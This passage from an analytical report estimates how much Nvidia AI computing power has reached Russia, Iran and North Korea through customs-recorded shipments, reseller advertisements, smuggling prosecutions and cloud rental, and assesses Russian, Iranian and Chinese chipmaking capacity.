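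If the explanation about brands is right, Yle's total leaves out much of the hardware that matters most for training. Data-centre chips of the H100's class usually travel inside servers that carry the names of Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and many smaller assemblers. At $30,000 each, the H100s in the eight-chip servers from India alone would be worth about $267 million, roughly two and a half times Yle's total. Yle's figure of "more than €100 million" is therefore safer to treat as a minimum for goods sold under Nvidia's own name than as an estimate of all the Nvidia hardware in Russia.

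### From shipments to training compute

If all 1,111 servers held eight H100s, Russia received 8,888 of them. Suppose someone put them all into one cluster and ran it for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of peak speed. With 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, roughly the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, the training formula gives:

**8,888 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

That is about 6% of the compute used for Grok 4 and about 3% of 10²⁷ FLOP, the working figure for the frontier in late 2026. The cluster would need nearly nine years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time, but a state still couldn't keep up, because the frontier would have moved on long before the run ended.

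The shipment looks larger by 2024 standards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the best open-weight models, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A single Russian owner of all 8,888 chips could in principle have done that much computing in about four months. When the last servers arrived, the chips equalled about 9% of the capacity of Colossus 1, then the largest AI data centre. They now equal 0.6% of the capacity of Colossus 2, even if all of them still work.

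Yle's total of $108 million gives a smaller number. If all of it had been spent on H100s at $30,000 each, it would have bought 3,600. The next table compares the two cases under the same assumptions as before.

| Assumed consignment | H100s | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers from India with confirmed H100s | 7,984 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 10 years |
| All servers from India | 8,888 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 years |
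| Yle's total, as if all H100s | 3,600 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 22 years |
| All servers from India plus Yle's total | 12,488 | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 6 years |

The real number of H100s in Yle's total must be well below 3,600. Some of the money was spent on Jetson modules, and some almost certainly on graphics cards. The records also begin in February 2022, months before Nvidia started delivering the H100. Middlemen usually charge extra for taking legal risks, so a Russian buyer may well have got fewer chips for the same money.

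The same money could buy more arithmetic than 3,600 H100s provide if it went to consumer cards, which are cheaper for their speed. At the RTX 5090's launch price of about $2,000, it would pay for 54,000 cards, which on paper could do as much 16-bit arithmetic as nearly 11,000 H100s. These cards would still be a poor way to train a large model, but thousands of engineers with one good card each could do much useful work on image recognition. The total does not rule out that most of the money was spent this way.

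Even the most generous row of the table falls far short of the frontier. It assumes that every Nvidia product in Yle's count was an H100, that all the Indian servers were full, and that one organisation got everything. To finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 100 days, Russia would need about 290,000 H100s on these assumptions, 23 times as many as in that row. At $30,000 each, they would cost $8.7 billion, excluding servers, buildings and power. Customs data have many gaps, but an undetected trade on that scale would be surprising because investigators noticed a shipment of 1,111 servers within months.

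### China's share of ordinary chips and of AI chips

China and Hong Kong supply most of Russia's imported chips. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei examined Russian customs records from 24 February to 31 December 2022 and counted 2,358 transactions in American-branded chips worth at least $100,000 each. About 75% of these came from Hong Kong or mainland China. In 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said China provided 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports. In 2025 EU officials attributed about 80% of all evasion of EU sanctions on Russia to China, including Hong Kong.

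These figures do not form a trend, because each measures something different. Nikkei counted transactions in American brands, Blinken spoke of microelectronics in general, and the EU figure covers much more than chips. Together they show only that China's share is very large. Hong Kong's part is also difficult to separate from the mainland's, since a trader can register a company in Hong Kong and ship from a warehouse in Shenzhen.

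"From China" can also mean several things. The Dell servers had an American brand, a Malaysian origin and an Indian sender, so an analyst could correctly assign them to any of the three countries. Many of the chips that reach Russia from China are likewise Western designs that Chinese traders have resold. A high Chinese share is therefore better evidence of China's role as a trading hub than of the output of its chip factories.

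Most of this trade is in ordinary chips, such as memory, power regulators and the small processors that control machines. In 2023 Russia imported more than $1.7 billion worth of American and European chips, including some made by Intel, AMD and Analog Devices, according to Russian customs records that Bloomberg reviewed. Yle's total is roughly $23 million a year, a little over 1% of that sum. Missile makers need ordinary chips in large numbers, so China's dominance in supplying them matters a great deal to the war. But that dominance is very weak evidence of who supplies data-centre AI chips, which could all have come from elsewhere without changing China's overall share much.

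Fortune (2024) reported that India had become the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia, and that India, Malaysia and Thailand were emerging as new hubs while Western governments pressured Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Officials said a main cause of India's growing role was Russia's large stock of rupees from oil sales, which it could most easily spend in India. India supplied far fewer restricted goods overall than China, but in the summer of 2024 more documented AI computing power reached Russia through India than through any other country.

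NEWSru.co.il's *Россия с 2022 года закупила чипы Nvidia* (2026) says that most of the 300 suppliers in Yle's data were registered in China, with others in the Emirates, Thailand and Serbia. But this is a count of companies, and a hundred Chinese traders with a box of graphics cards each would have delivered much less computing power than one Indian exporter with 8,888 H100s.

### What the records leave out

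Some chips reach Russia without an ordinary import declaration. Russia is in a customs union with Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, so goods that have cleared customs in one of those countries can go on to Russia without clearing it again. A computer that reaches Russia through Kazakhstan, for example, appears in the available records only as an import to Kazakhstan. Travellers can also carry chips in their luggage. Eight loose H100s would fit in a few suitcases, but a complete server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so moving thousands of servers this way is harder.

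A customs declaration doesn't reliably show whether a machine works or how long it will keep working. Dell offers no support in Russia, and large clusters break often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, most of them caused by hardware faults. Meta could replace failed parts from stock, but a Russian operator would have to import spares by the same uncertain routes or take them from other servers. The number of usable chips is therefore probably falling faster in Russia than in an American data centre.

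Customs records often trace the servers no further than the recipient, which may not be the final user. Main Chain and I.S are trading companies, and they could have resold the servers to any mix of banks, search engines, universities and weapons makers. They could also have sold some abroad, since Chinese buyers were paying high prices for H100s in 2024. A resale within Russia leaves no customs record, and an export would appear only in a different set of declarations. The evidence therefore doesn't support headlines that describe the servers as military equipment, although a link to the defence industry is quite possible.

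It is just as uncertain whether the 8,888 chips ever worked together. The servers would need around 11 megawatts in total, which a large Russian data centre could easily supply, so electricity would not have forced anyone to spread them out. Networking them might have been harder, because a cluster of this size normally needs about one fast network card per accelerator, hundreds of switches and many thousands of cables. Records of the same importers buying that equipment in matching quantities would be strong evidence of a training cluster. The published findings on the Indian shipments list only servers, each of which could be running alone in a different customer's rack.

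## What sellers' offers, prosecutions and sanctions monitors show

Customs records miss deals that fall through, chips that cross a border undeclared, and computing power rented abroad. Advertisements, court papers and sanctions monitors' reports fill some of these gaps. These sources contain very little about AI chips in Iran and North Korea, where most public evidence comes from research papers that name the hardware.

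### Chinese offers to Russian buyers

On 12 October 2026 Foshan Runli Technology, a reseller in southern China, advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's HGX B300 chips on its Russian-language Telegram channel. The servers were in Malaysia, and Runli planned to send them to Hong Kong and then to Russia "or any other country by agreement". The post appears in *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, a November 2026 study by WireScreen, an American firm that sells data on Chinese companies. The study identifies several Chinese resellers that advertise Nvidia chips to Russian buyers on public Telegram channels. Runli, which declined to comment, has posted dozens of such offers since November 2025.

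A month before, Runli had offered a single server with eight B300s, the usual number for this type of machine. If the 80 servers also hold eight each, the offer comes to:

**80 × 8 = 640 B300s**

On paper, a B300 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so the 640 chips are equivalent to roughly 1,450 H100s. That is about a sixth of the computing power that may have reached Russia through India in 2024, and about a thousandth of Colossus 2. Running together at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the chips would take about 20 weeks to match the computation used to train Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, and about 55 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times.

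Runli's smaller offers would be enough for a buyer who only wants to run a model. One post listed two Lenovo servers, each with eight H200s and 1.128 terabytes of memory. Either could hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with 128 gigabytes left for working data. Runli promised delivery with customs clearance and full documentation, which is plausible because Russian law allows the import. Another post advertised rugged laptops with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics for "military and special projects".

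None of these posts proves a delivery. A broker can advertise servers that belong to someone else, and several brokers can advertise the same ones. Runli is at least a real exporter, since WireScreen found trade data showing that it had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years. Proving that the B300s arrived would require something like a Russian import declaration naming the model, or a serial number from a machine running in Russia.

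On 19 November, the day the new American rule on rented compute and shipments to Southeast Asia took effect, Runli warned its readers that chips already held in Malaysia or Hong Kong might no longer be legal to re-export. The warning was odd, because US law already forbade sending such servers to Russia. Runli may have misunderstood the law, or wanted to prepare customers for higher prices. The rule seems to have disrupted the first leg of the route. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites *Financial Times* sources who said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. Halting new shipments does not affect servers already in a Malaysian warehouse.

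### A Russian machine designed for banned chips

Delta Computers, a Moscow server maker, launched the Sprut XL on 2 December 2025 and marketed it as Russia's most powerful AI platform. The company's product sheet, *Delta Sprut XL*, lists "up to 20 NVIDIA H200/H100" among the supported graphics adapters, or up to 25 RTX PRO 6000 cards. Another, undated version gives the limits as 24 and 29. It also says the machine will soon be "in the register", which probably means the government's register of Russian-made electronics. Being listed there helps a product in state purchasing, even if its main processors are American.

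Twenty H200s together have about 2.8 terabytes of memory, enough to run the largest open-weight models. But NVLink connects them only in groups of four, and each group has 564 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would have to be split across at least two groups, which would exchange data over slower links. A cluster of 1,000 chips would require 50 machines with 20 chips each and a fast network between them.

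The sheet is good evidence that Delta's engineers designed the slots, power supply and cooling for H200s, which the company would hardly have done if it thought its customers could never get any. The sheet does not show how many machines Delta has sold or what went into them, and a customer could fill a Sprut XL with RTX PRO 6000 cards instead. Sokolov goes further in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, writing that the Sprut XL uses smuggled AI chips. That is likely for any unit that contains H200s, since Nvidia does not sell to Russia, but Sokolov bases the claim on the list of supported parts and a remark by Delta's founder, Andrey Chernyshev. He said in May 2025, half a year before the launch, that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips".

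### The much larger trade with China

American prosecutors have concentrated on China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a large diversion scheme, for which a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker were indicted in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, under the pretence that it would use them itself, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection.

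At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The documented total for Russia since 2022 is smaller, at $408 million if its two components do not overlap. These are the $300 million in servers from India and the $108 million in Nvidia products reported by Morales (2026) in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro, converts the $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents, 16 times the Indian shipments. Some of that may not have reached China, and these are mostly still allegations. The broker has since pleaded guilty and the co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

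The value cited in a criminal case can be well above the value of the chips that arrived. In the Operation Gatekeeper investigation, a Houston businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported "and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China. At $30,000 each, those are worth $53 million, a third of the $160 million.

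In July 2026 Singapore charged four firms with fraud over false statements about where servers were going, according to ServerNews' *В Сингапуре обвинили четыре фирмы в контрабанде подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA в Китай* (2026). In October US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on a charge of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, as Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports. If the charge is true, the servers he sent were worth about as much as the largest shipment known to have reached Russia.

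The largest sums involve Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia hardware and supplied computing power in Southeast Asia. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, says some of the largest deals were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One entry is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. At about $3.45 million apiece, these are probably full racks, which usually hold 72 chips each. If so, the order covers about 31,700 chips, roughly 50 times as many as Runli offered.

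The $13.3 billion is an uncertain measure of hardware because it also includes deposits, loans and linked transactions that may count the same machines more than once. The records do not show chips entering China or who used the computing power, but other evidence raises the suspicion that chips did reach China. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Washington blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026, and Alibaba disputes the decision on Apex.

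| Case | Destination | Amount | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers from India, 2024 | Russia | $300 million | Declared shipments |
| Nvidia goods since 2022 | Russia | $108 million | Declared shipments |
| Runli's offer, October 2026 | Russia or elsewhere | 640 B300s, if eight per server | Advertisement |
| Hao Global | China | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas |
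| Server maker's co-founder and two others | China | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Indictment, one guilty plea |
| Megaspeed | Data centres in Southeast Asia | $13.3 billion in contracts and related deals | Internal records |

Alibaba could make such deals because it had a subsidiary in Singapore with access to ordinary banks, and because renting chips abroad was legal for most Chinese companies until November 2026. It could also commit enough money to make new data centres worth building. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) mentions agreements with Apex for computing capacity through 2028. Large Russian banks and technology companies would struggle to make similar deals, because many are under blocking sanctions and a Singapore supplier that took their money would risk losing access to dollars and to Nvidia. Iranian and North Korean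 customers would find it even harder.

Chinese demand also raises black-market chip prices for other buyers. Epoch AI lists a Chinese order of 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each, and says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A reseller with 80 B300 servers in Malaysia has many rich customers who are closer than Russia.

### Iran: gaming cards and drone parts

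As of early December 2026, no known public US case documents a shipment of H100-class chips to Iran. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says the chips seized in Operation Gatekeeper were going to China "and other restricted locations", but that phrase could mean Hong Kong as easily as Iran.

US cases about Iranian procurement tend to involve simpler electronics. In December 2024 prosecutors charged two men over American technology for an Iranian company that makes drone navigation systems. In July 2025 they announced the arrest of the head of a Tehran engineering company over computer processors and railway signalling equipment. In February 2025 the Treasury sanctioned six companies in Hong Kong and mainland China for supplying parts to Iranian drone makers. These cases show that Iran has working purchasing networks in places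 where resellers also trade AI chips, but it is not known whether anyone has used the networks to buy those chips.

Research papers give a little more detail about what Iranian laboratories have. In 2024 a team at the University of Tehran released PersianMind, a Persian version of one of Meta's open-weight models, and said it used four RTX 3090s. These are gaming cards from 2020 with 24 gigabytes of memory each, so the four together have slightly more memory than one H100. Iranian online shops openly sell Nvidia gaming cards, so military laboratories could probably get a few hundred without trouble. Papers are a poor guide to the best hardware in Iran, however, because a university group names only the machine it used for one experiment, and a weapons laboratory with better equipment has strong reasons not to publish.

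### North Korea: one card model and no quantities

The evidence for North Korea comes mainly from its scientists' publications. A report of 30 November 2025 by South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy found that North Korean researchers had used Nvidia gaming cards in recent AI studies. Particle.news' *South Korean Report* gives the model as "RTX 2700", which does not exist. It is probably a misprint of RTX 2070, a 2018 card with 8 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of an H100's. The researchers worked on face recognition, tracking several objects at once, voice synthesis and accent recognition, and tried to get good results with limited computing power. Parameter's *North Korea Uses Nvidia GPUs to Advance AI Research* adds that the country has not deployed cutting-edge models. Neither account gives the number of cards used.

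This work would need only a few old graphics cards, so the studies are consistent with North Korea having very little hardware or keeping its better machines for secret projects. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a survey published by 38 North, a Washington website that specialises in the country, says sanctions may have frustrated attempts to buy hardware but calls any assessment of current capabilities extremely speculative.

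Some of the computing may also have taken place outside North Korea. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searches journal articles and conference papers for AI research that North Koreans wrote with foreign colleagues. If such a paper names a powerful graphics card, the card may be in the foreign colleague's laboratory. An analyst who counts only cards inside North Korea, however, will miss any that its researchers can use through colleagues abroad.

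Official monitors have added little about chips. The UN panel of experts on North Korea reported on subjects such as oil transfers, luxury goods and cybercrime until it closed in April 2024. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, then founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. Neither body is known to have published a count of data-centre AI chips in the country.

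The new team's second report, from October 2025, suggests that North Korea could pay for some advanced chips. It put the country's cryptocurrency thefts from January 2024 to September 2025 at about $2.8 billion, enough to buy more than 90,000 H100s at $30,000 each. The government has many other uses for the money, and it would still need someone willing to sell and deliver thousands of heavy servers. But its small economy alone doesn't rule out a purchase of a few hundred or even a few thousand chips.

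### Renting from abroad

A sanctioned user can avoid smuggling chips by renting them in another country. Data Center Dynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers to train* describes a 38 North analysis warning that North Korea could set up shell companies and use them to open cloud accounts. The analysis does not accuse any provider, and there is no public case of North Korea training a model this way.

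There are documented cases of sanctioned users using foreign computers for other purposes. In July 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get remote jobs at American companies under false names. She kept the employers' laptops at her home so the workers would appear to be in the United States, and investigators seized more than 90 laptops. In 2023 the security company Halcyon reported that Cloudzy, a hosting firm registered in the United States, almost certainly operated from Tehran. Halcyon found that hacking groups linked to several governments, including those of Iran, North Korea and Russia, had used Cloudzy's servers. Cloudzy's chief executive said only a small share of its customers were malicious.

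These cases involved ordinary laptops and servers, but they are useful mainly because they involve the same deceptions a renter of AI chips would need. The North Koreans passed identity checks at hundreds of companies, including large ones. Cloudzy rented capacity from other providers, who had little reason to know who the final customer was.

An older Iranian case did involve training, though the model was small even by the standards of 2020. The team behind ParsBERT, a Persian language model released that year, thanked a Google programme that gives researchers free access to the company's AI chips. Some of the team worked at universities in Tehran and others in Sweden and Australia, so Google may have dealt only with someone outside Iran.

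Small rentals are cheap and easy to overlook. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a customer could rent eight H100s for 30 days for $14,400, which would be more than enough to adapt an open-weight model or train an image-recognition network. A 100-day frontier training run would require renting hundreds of thousands of chips at once, and very few companies could supply them. The public record contains no rental of that size for Russia, Iran or North Korea.

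American and South Korean officials usually worry more about how North Korea uses other people's AI models. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes AI as a cheap way for the country to strengthen its asymmetric strategies. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported banning accounts apparently linked to North Korean job fraud. Such users benefit from frontier AI through an ordinary subscription, without needing their own chips.

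### How each source misleads

Prosecutions reveal failed schemes long after the shipments. Ten months passed between the alleged shipments of spring 2025 and the indictment, so a similar scheme for Russia in 2026 might not become public until 2027. American prosecutors also need a suspect they can reach. The schemes that supplied China often involved people in California or Texas, but an Indian exporter can sell to a Russian importer without involving anyone in the United States.

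To correct for undetected cases, Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power is detected, with a median of 25%. It bases these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If only 10% of the trade with Russia had been detected, the 8,888 chips from India would imply a true total of about 89,000. Under the assumptions used for the Indian servers, a single cluster of that many chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eleven months. This is the most worrying estimate the evidence allows, and it is probably far too high. The chips would have cost about $2.7 billion, and the cluster would need around 110 megawatts. One large shipment is also a very weak basis for estimating how many others there were. The method does not work for Iran and North Korea, because their detected totals are zero and the estimate would therefore be zero at any detection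 rate.

Advertisements err in the other direction, overstating the trade because sellers gain from looking bigger than they are. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were patchy and likely unreliable. Reporters in China can at least check whether the trade is real. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes meetings with middlemen in Hong Kong and on the mainland, and with repair shops that worked on banned chips. Foreign reporters would take much greater risks doing the same in Moscow or Tehran.

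Sanctions monitors can count only the chips that appear in records. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 56 chips worth $1.7 million at Chinese universities and research institutes, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Together these were worth 0.3% of the $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the flow.

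Comparing two countries' trade statistics can also reveal signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in such exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. This method needs detailed figures from both countries, but Russia has stopped publishing them and North Korea never did. A few hundred accelerators in Pyongyang could therefore easily go unnoticed by every monitor. Twenty thousand would be harder to hide, because they would need about 25 megawatts of steady power in a country with chronic electricity shortages.

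## Whether sanctioned states can supply one another: production figures and trade

Russia, Iran and North Korea trade with each other in weapons, fuel and soldiers, but none of them makes AI chips, so trade among the three can only redistribute the chips they already have. China makes AI chips, and the three countries' chances of getting more from outside the group depend almost entirely on how many China can spare and whether it wants to sell them.

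### What the four states exchange

Iran began sending Russia Shahed attack drones in 2022 and then helped it set up a factory for them at Alabuga in Tatarstan. Leaked documents put the price at about $1.75 billion for 6,000 drones, including the technology to build them. Russia now makes far more of the drones than Iran ever delivered. But Iran taught Russia to mass-produce an airframe with a small engine and simple electronics, and the chips in those electronics came from abroad.

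North Korea sent Russia up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, according to the first report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It also sent more than 10,000 soldiers. In return, Russia supplied air defence systems, jamming equipment and more than a million barrels of refined oil. China buys most of Iran's oil exports and about two million barrels of oil a day from Russia. It also accounts for nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade.

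| From | To | Main goods | Possible effect on AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Russia | Drones and the know-how to build them | None directly |
| North Korea | Russia | Shells, missiles, soldiers | None directly |
| Russia | North Korea | Oil, air defence, jamming equipment | Fuel for generators, perhaps some imported chips |
| Russia | Iran | Aircraft, satellite launches | Perhaps some imported chips |
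| Russia and Iran | China | Oil | Money that they can spend on Chinese electronics |
| China | All three | Machinery, vehicles, electronics | The only possible source of new AI chips |

Even a small share of one sanctioned state's imported chips could matter to another. If Russia gave North Korea 500 of the H100s that arrived from India in 2024, about 6% of that shipment, North Korea could run strong open-weight models on them. There is no public evidence that Russia has done this. Pooling chips would not bring Russia, Iran and North Korea close to the frontier. Even the highest count for Russia, 12,488 H100s, is about 4% of what a 100-day frontier training run needs, and Iran and North Korea have no documented data-centre chips to add.

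### Making an AI chip

The first step is design, in which engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software, most of it American, and simulate the result before manufacturing. Russia has competent designers, such as MCST, which develops the Elbrus server processors. Before 2022 they usually sent their best designs to TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing, which Carnegie Endowment (2023) attributes to the weakness of the Soviet chip industry and its break-up in 1991. Russia is also short of design tools. Its industry ministry planned a tender in 2026 for software to design 28-nanometre chips, according to CNews' *В России создадут САПР для проектирования чипов 28 нм* (2026).

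Next, a fabrication plant, or fab, prints the design onto silicon wafers with light, one layer at a time. Chipmakers name each generation of this process in nanometres. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5-nanometre-class process, using ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the finest layers. China cannot buy these machines, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment and prints the finest patterns in several overlapping exposures, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

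Some chips on every wafer have defects, and the share that work is the yield. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random:

**yield ≈ e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)**

Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 contains two of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the pieces to improve its yield at SMIC (the share of pieces that work), accepting less computing power per chip. If a fab had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger pieces would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones.

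The third component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking memory chips and wiring the layers together vertically. A packaging plant then mounts the memory beside the processor on a slice of silicon with thousands of tiny connections. A mistake at this stage can ruin several good parts.

Finally, a chip needs software that divides the work among thousands of processors and keeps them busy. Nvidia has been developing CUDA for almost two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much harder to use. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, which is probably more support than a Russian bank would get. Even with their help, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

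### Russia's plan for 28 nanometres

Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker, was working at 180 to 90 nanometres in 2024 and planned to mass-produce 65-nanometre chips by 2028, according to www1.ru's *«Микрон» может начать производство микрочипов топологии 65 нм* (2024). The more ambitious goal is 28 nanometres by 2030. Notebookcheck reports that MCST's deputy director, Konstantin Trushkin, expected the first suitable fabs to open between 2028 and 2030.

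That date already looks too early. Element, the group that owns Mikron, is planning a plant in Tatarstan that will start with 55-to-40-nanometre chips. *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026) puts 28-nanometre chips five years away, in 2031 at the earliest. *В России построят три новых микроэлектронных фабрики* (CNews, 2026) reports another plan to open three new fabs by 2031, one of them for 14-nanometre chips. Under that plan, Russia would have to go from 90 to 14 nanometres in about five years, which took TSMC more than a decade with access to the best equipment in the world.

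Russia's chipmaking equipment is further behind than its fabs. A state-backed centre completed a lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips in March 2025 and aimed to demonstrate a 130-nanometre version in 2026. Deputy prime minister Denis Manturov now expects that version in 2027, according to PlayGround.ru's *В 2027 году в РФ появится отечественный литограф для выпуска чипов*. The government's target for 2030 is a machine for 65 or 90 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia to spend $2.54 billion on its own chipmaking tools industry*. A 28-nanometre fab would therefore need foreign machines, and Element seems to be looking to China for them. CNews' *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству чипов 55-40 нм* (2026) reports that the company has found "technology donors" there.

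Google's first in-house AI chip, which it began using in 2015, gives an idea of what Russia could do with a working 28-nanometre fab, because TSMC made it on a 28-nanometre process. The chip performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so on paper about 22 would match an H100, and 4.3 million would match 200,000 H100s. But it could only run trained models, and it read its memory at about a hundredth of the H100's speed. A Russian version would be useful for recognising images in a data centre, but it would be nearly useless for training a frontier model, even if the fab opened on time. Smaller chips from the same fab could go into drones and radios.

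These plants could more realistically make military electronics, but even for those the official schedule is slow. Russia aims to make most key types of military chip at home by 2036, according to CNews' *Россия намерена выпускать чипы для военной промышленности на своей территории* (2026).

Sberbank, the country's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat model, is also trying to avoid the need for smaller transistors. In June 2026 it presented a prototype processor that computes with light. Xinhua's *Sberbank unveils Russia's first optical computing processor for AI* (2026) gives its speed as more than a billion matrix multiplications a second, but how fast that is depends on the size of the matrices. If each operation multiplied an 8-by-8 matrix by a vector, the prototype would perform about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations a second, and an H100 would be about 15,000 times faster. Optical chips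 may become important, but a prototype of this kind is many years from replacing a data-centre chip.

Iran and North Korea are less advanced at chipmaking. Iran has university clean rooms and state electronics factories that can assemble circuit boards and make simple devices, but no known commercial production of modern processors. North Korea built a small pilot plant for integrated circuits in the 1980s with United Nations help, but nothing published since then shows a North Korean fab making a modern processor. Either state could have a secret workshop for simple military chips, but a secret advanced fab is much less plausible because it would need billions of dollars' worth of foreign machines and regular visits from the people who maintain them.

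### How many chips China makes

Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026), published in March, before mass production began. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese market report, still cited the figure on 30 November. It is still a target, and Huawei has not published how many chips it has delivered.

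The 950PR is only part of Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and infers how many of each type it will make from the memory available for that type.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
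| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Together these chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output for the year. Roughly a third of the Ascends depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it could make chips equivalent to only about a million H100s a year by 2028.

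Analysts disagree about whether SMIC is also holding Huawei back. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* points to weak yields and an estimated eight months from the start of a wafer to a finished processor. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, of which Huawei's Ascend processors would need at most 20,000. Both can be right, because SMIC can make up for poor yields by starting more wafers if it has the capacity. But extra processors are of little use to Huawei without enough memory.

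The memory shortage is well documented. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, writes that no Chinese company has HBM in volume yet, which suggests that even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. A Shenzhen broker said the price of one common type had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 per unit in a year. A Russian customer who had to supply the HBM would need to obtain two scarce and restricted products, the chip and its memory, instead of one.

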